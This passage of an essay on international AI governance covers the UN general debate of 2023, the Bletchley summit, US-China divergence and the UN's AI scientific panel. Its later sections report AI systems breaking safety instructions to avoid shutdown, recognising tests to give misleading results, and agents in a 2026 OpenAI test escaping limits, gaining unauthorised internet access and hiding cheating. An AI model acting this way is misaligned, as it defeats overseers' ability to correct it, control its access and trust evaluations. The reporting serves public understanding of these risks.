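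Venezuela and Nicaragua were more concerned with who controls the technology. Yván Gil, Venezuela's foreign minister, wanted regulation to stop AI and other new tools from ending up in the hands of a few. He also objected to their use against "legitimate governments", a phrase that a government could easily turn against its critics. Denis Moncada, Nicaragua's foreign minister, argued that the "blood and resources" of exploited peoples had made these advances possible and demanded that those peoples share fully in the benefits.

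Cheap access to an American chatbot would partly meet Indonesia's request. It would not address Venezuela's complaint, because the American company would still decide how the chatbot worked and who could use it. Wider access can also conflict with safety. Guterres had warned in July that the technical and financial barriers to AI were already low for criminals and terrorists, and a rural clinic and a fraudster can both use the same freely available model. Scholz and Marsudi did not say how they would balance access and safety.

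### Autonomous weapons

The debate's most specific demands concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. In his July speech, Guterres had proposed a binding treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war. In September he asked only for "new governance frameworks", but several governments asked for more.

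Gallagher called for negotiations on a binding agreement and for a moratorium on the weapons until the negotiations were complete. He argued that only human beings can judge the ethics of their actions and bear responsibility for them. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, announced a General Assembly resolution on the subject with Austria and Mexico. The Assembly adopted one that December by 152 votes to 4. It asked Guterres to collect governments' views but did not ban any weapons.

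Singapore's Vivian Balakrishnan told the Assembly that autonomous weapons were "already with us". He said fear of mutual destruction had restrained the nuclear powers during the Cold War, though there were still several close calls. He wanted talks to begin at the UN and cited a UN working group on cybersecurity, which Singapore chaired, as proof that governments could make steady progress on a new technology.

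A ban would be difficult to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and its owner may be able to switch between the two by changing the software. Countries at war also have a strong incentive to keep any weapon that works.

### Is the UN the right place?

Critics of the UN's role objected that the organisation, as AP noted, seeks consensus among a very large membership and often moves slowly. Guterres answered by pointing to the *Safer*, a decaying oil tanker off Yemen. The UN had organised the removal of its million barrels of oil the month before, when "no one else could or would". The operation succeeded, but nobody was competing to prevent it, whereas in AI, companies and countries expect to gain by moving ahead of one another.

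Scholz gave a different reply to people who consider the UN paralysed, saying that the obstruction of a few states, however influential, should not obscure how much the great majority agree on. This is persuasive for principles such as the ban on conquest, which the majority can keep affirming, but less so for AI, where agreement among 190 countries would achieve little if the two countries with the leading developers stayed out.

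Some doubted that the UN could do much about AI, because companies, not governments, were building it. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told AP that governments can still "influence the direction that AI takes". They can regulate it and pay for research and training in places without rich technology companies. Aviation supports his point, since private companies build and fly most aircraft under rules that governments agreed through ICAO. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, welcomed the UN's efforts to "harmonize all the conversations". Google had helped to build a UN data website, and it had much to gain from a single set of rules that it had helped to shape.

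Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, said at an event in the New York Public Library that the biggest issue for countries like his was whether they would get to use AI to improve people's lives at the same pace as the West. He added that "even the conversation on governance has been led from the West". That complaint partly supports governing AI through the UN. Omar Al-Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, valued the UN's meetings above the others that week because the UN was the only body that included everyone. Gill, who is from India, agreed that discussions of AI's promise and peril had left too little room for access and opportunity.

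A say in how AI is governed would not give Nigeria the money or computing power to develop it, however. Rose Nakasi, a computer scientist at Makerere University in Uganda, was using AI to find malaria parasites in photographs of blood samples, for places with too few pathologists. Tijani wanted to see projects like this, and Google's charitable arm had recently given Nakasi's laboratory $1.5 million.

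Mia Mottley of Barbados supported Guterres's efforts, although she had said that climate change left little attention for AI. Guterres shared her priorities to some extent, calling the overheating planet "the most immediate threat to our future". Mottley wanted a regulatory framework because she feared that fake news would leave citizens without shared facts and that democracy could not survive without them. She said people would one day ask whether leaders had tried to preserve democracy or had let it crumble.

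## Where the positions parted, and what the advisory body and the Bletchley summit showed

Guterres launched his advisory body on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. He and the British organisers differed on who should meet to deal with AI, which harms to take up first, and what kind of institution to build. Speakers in New York had already disagreed on all three.

The plans for the advisory body and the Bletchley summit predated the general debate. Guterres had proposed such a body in 2020, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, and Sunak had announced the summit in June 2023. In his speech to the Assembly, Guterres did publicly commit to dates for the body's work. Its members started late but published an interim report in December, within the year as he had promised. The text that governments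 agreed at Bletchley closely follows Dowden's list of dangers, but he was describing a plan his government already had, so the resemblance is weak evidence that his speech changed anything.

### Who should convene

Guterres chose the advisory body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They were drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but served in a personal capacity and could not make commitments on anyone else's behalf. The Bletchley summit brought together governments, which can make commitments, but Britain chose which ones to invite. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Three of the 28 (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) are in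 Africa.

Sunak invited China despite objections from some politicians in his own party. China attended and endorsed the declaration, as did the United States. On the second day, a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. China, which had helped to describe the danger, is not on the list and had no part in the testing plan.

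The governments that endorsed the declaration committed themselves to little. They resolved to work together to identify, understand and, "as appropriate", act on the risks of frontier AI, and to support an international network of safety research. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the UK government's text. The declaration assigns companies a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of powerful systems, but no government promised to make them test a model or to stop the release of one that failed.

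At the Bletchley summit, Guterres argued for a wider forum. UN News reported that he counted more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of them overlapping, and wanted global oversight based on the UN Charter to prevent gaps between them. His new advisory body, which he called "truly universal", had members from every region, but about 160 countries had no citizen on it.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made its strongest argument for a UN role by counting the countries left out of other initiatives. It checked which countries had joined each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group, whereas all 29 in the Western group had joined at least one.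 This supports the Nigerian minister's complaint in 2023 that the West had led the conversation, but it does not show that adding the 118 countries would produce better rules, or that the countries with the leading developers would follow them.

The UN has done badly by the second test. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, on the advisory body's recommendation. The panel (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. But the United States has moved away from the UN since Biden's speech.

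Under Biden, the United States worked through both the UN and the AI summits. In March 2024, four months after Bletchley, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and a month later, at a summit in Paris, his government declined to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain, which had started the series of summits, did not sign either, but China and 57 other countries endorsed the statement, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*.

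That September, Trump told the general debate that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to help verify compliance. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States was alone in opposing the UN's plans. The administration believed that international bodies favoured burdensome rules and were open to Chinese influence. It preferred to spread American standards by selling American technology abroad. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

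China kept to its 2023 position and continued to support the UN, but it was also building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). No Western country and few African ones took part. The United States had its own group, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories. Many of them wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models, because the US government had held up the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5.

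The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly on AI. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had helped to make AI a subject of practical talks between the two countries. In September the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Biden had promised such cooperation with "competitors" in 2023, but he had also promised to work through the UN, which Trump rejects.

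To compare the forums fairly, we would need an example of one getting a country with leading developers to accept a limit it would otherwise have refused. Neither Bletchley nor the UN has done this. The argument for small groups will be much stronger if the American and Chinese governments use their channel to warn each other of a dangerous incident. It will be weaker if other countries then ignore rules they had no part in writing, for instance by hosting developers who want to avoid them.

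### Which harms should come first

At Bletchley the signatories called privacy, bias and fairness "critically important", but their work programme focused on frontier AI. They feared it could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. One reason they gave, as Dowden had, was that such models are hard to understand and predict.

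When Guterres launched the advisory body a week earlier, he declined to go into "a host of doomsday scenarios", according to the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, and spoke instead about disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and fraud. At Bletchley he came somewhat closer to his hosts' position, and first raised the release of powerful models without enough safeguards. He also raised the effects on jobs and culture, the concentration of AI companies in a few countries, and growing inequality, which he described as "a reality" rather than a risk.

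The advisory body's position stayed close to that of Guterres. Its interim report set out five principles, beginning with inclusive government of AI for everyone's benefit. The summary of its final report names bias, surveillance, false output from language models, disinformation, threats to peace and the energy that AI consumes. It does not mention extinction, but it says that no one understands AI well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". It also counts "missed uses" as a loss, meaning benefits people never get because they lack the skills or equipment, or do not trust the technology. On that view, a clinic that goes without a useful diagnostic tool has suffered a harm from AI. Indonesia or Nigeria could readily support this idea, which appears in the Bletchley text only in a milder form, as help for developing countries.

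The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report came out on 1 July 2026, gave much more space to the dangers that had worried Dowden. It discussed them alongside harms that were already happening. AI-made child abuse material was spreading, and investigators had linked several deaths to chatbots that reinforced whatever their users believed. The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In laboratories, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some could recognise a test and give misleading results, which undermines the external testing that Dowden had proposed as a remedy.

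Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, had signed the extinction statement and sat on the British taskforce, so his agreement with Dowden is no surprise. The other members' agreement is better evidence, because they include specialists in health, language and children's lives online, and come from countries as far apart politically as the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The other chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly on 19 June that agreement among 40 people had pushed the text towards the centre. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). No member had to endorse every point, so the report does not show how many of them would put loss of control first.

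The panel soon had evidence from a real incident as well as laboratory results. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test that OpenAI had started. The agents got round the limits of the test, gained unauthorised internet access and hid their attempts to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files using a software tool not designed for the purpose. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for a loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

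How much this proves depends on which of those conditions one blames. The panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and to that extent the break-in was a familiar kind of accident that better security would have prevented. But it also found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. Better security does not remove that tendency, and a more capable agent may find a way past the security measures. The incident is therefore good evidence of misalignment and concealment, but much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control.

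American officials drew no such lesson from the earlier warnings. In September 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", as CSIS notes. Many other governments take the risk more seriously but still do not put it first. Before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, it asked participants for their priorities. Governments ranked building their own capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings. Governments also differed on human rights. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all appealed to human rights law, although Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the Assembly only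 weeks before.

Part of this disagreement is factual, and research could narrow it. Guterres's order of priorities would look sensible if the violations stopped once developers changed how they train agents, and Dowden's would if they continued despite good security. The panel warned that such evidence may arrive too late to be useful, a problem it called an "evidence dilemma". The two sides also disagree about whose losses matter most, and no experiment will settle whether a government should spend money on a rural clinic or on preventing an unlikely disaster. But some spending could serve both sides' priorities. Training people to assess the most capable models, for example, would improve both a country's capacity and its safety. The panel reported that most countries, including many rich ones, lack this expertise.

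### What kind of institution

Sánchez had offered in 2023 to host a future international AI agency, but the advisory body did not propose one. One of its members, Viveros Álvarez, said it was not yet recommending an agency with enforcement powers, according to Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*. In its final report of September 2024, the advisory body instead proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a fund, help with training and data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. These proposals were closer to the climate panel Guterres had mentioned than to the nuclear inspectorate.

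Governments committed to two of the ideas, a panel and a dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that same month. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly approved the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, a few weeks before Kratsios rejected global governance. This is the strongest case that the general debate of 2023 had an effect, because Guterres had promoted both the advisory body and the compact there. But he had planned both before he spoke, and the agreement came from the negotiations.

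The AI panel has worked much faster than the climate panel. Its members started work in February 2026, published a report in July and finished a brief on the Hugging Face break-in by 21 September. That same month, 128 delegations raised AI in the general debate. But the panel depends on what companies choose to disclose and has no right to inspect their models. It also doesn't cover military uses, so it cannot examine the autonomous weapons that Gallagher and Balakrishnan had warned about.

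The advisory body had asked for the dialogue to meet twice a year. It meets once a year, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, Brookings reports. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would double once or twice between the two sessions. Dowden said in 2023 that even yearly meetings would be too rare.

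Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*; EJIL: Talk! gives a figure of nearly 170 states. The United States sent only working-level officials. The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, summed up the areas of agreement, such as closing the gap in computing power and skills, but the participants adopted no rules. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statements contained very little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace, and wider access to the technology was the one theme likely to lead to commitments. That would suit the governments that had put capacity first.

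At the time of the Bletchley summit, Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, as Dowden had hoped, and it examines AI models. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The United States has a similar centre, which has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 to evaluate their models before release, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before a release, but rules out any compulsory licence. Biden's aim of making systems "safe before they are released" therefore still depends largely on the companies' consent.

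Bletchley also led to an international scientific review of AI safety, which Britain asked Bengio to lead. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, a year and a half before the UN panel's report. Bengio now helps to lead both efforts. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July 2026 thought the two reports had brought different forums closer to agreement on the risks, and noted that both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The two reports partly duplicate each other, but the UN's has a standing with developing countries that a British project could not easily gain.

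The summits drifted from their first purpose. After Bletchley came Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with Geneva to follow in 2027. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a clear move away from safety and governance and towards innovation and national AI champions. Some of the safety work went to side events. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, and describes a series that has grown in size and in the range of countries taking part. The two accounts can both be true, because as hosts invited more countries, they had more reason to talk about what those countries wanted, and in Geneva that turned out to be capacity.

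None of this yet shows whether the world needs an agency with powers of its own. The lighter arrangements would be enough if companies let independent testers examine their models, withheld those that failed and reported incidents. The advisory body had wanted governments to use the dialogue to share reports of serious AI incidents voluntarily, and the Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious one to discuss in New York. If a company hid such an incident, or released a model that testers had found dangerous, supporters of an inspectorate would have their best argument so far, though they would still have to persuade the United States to admit inspectors.
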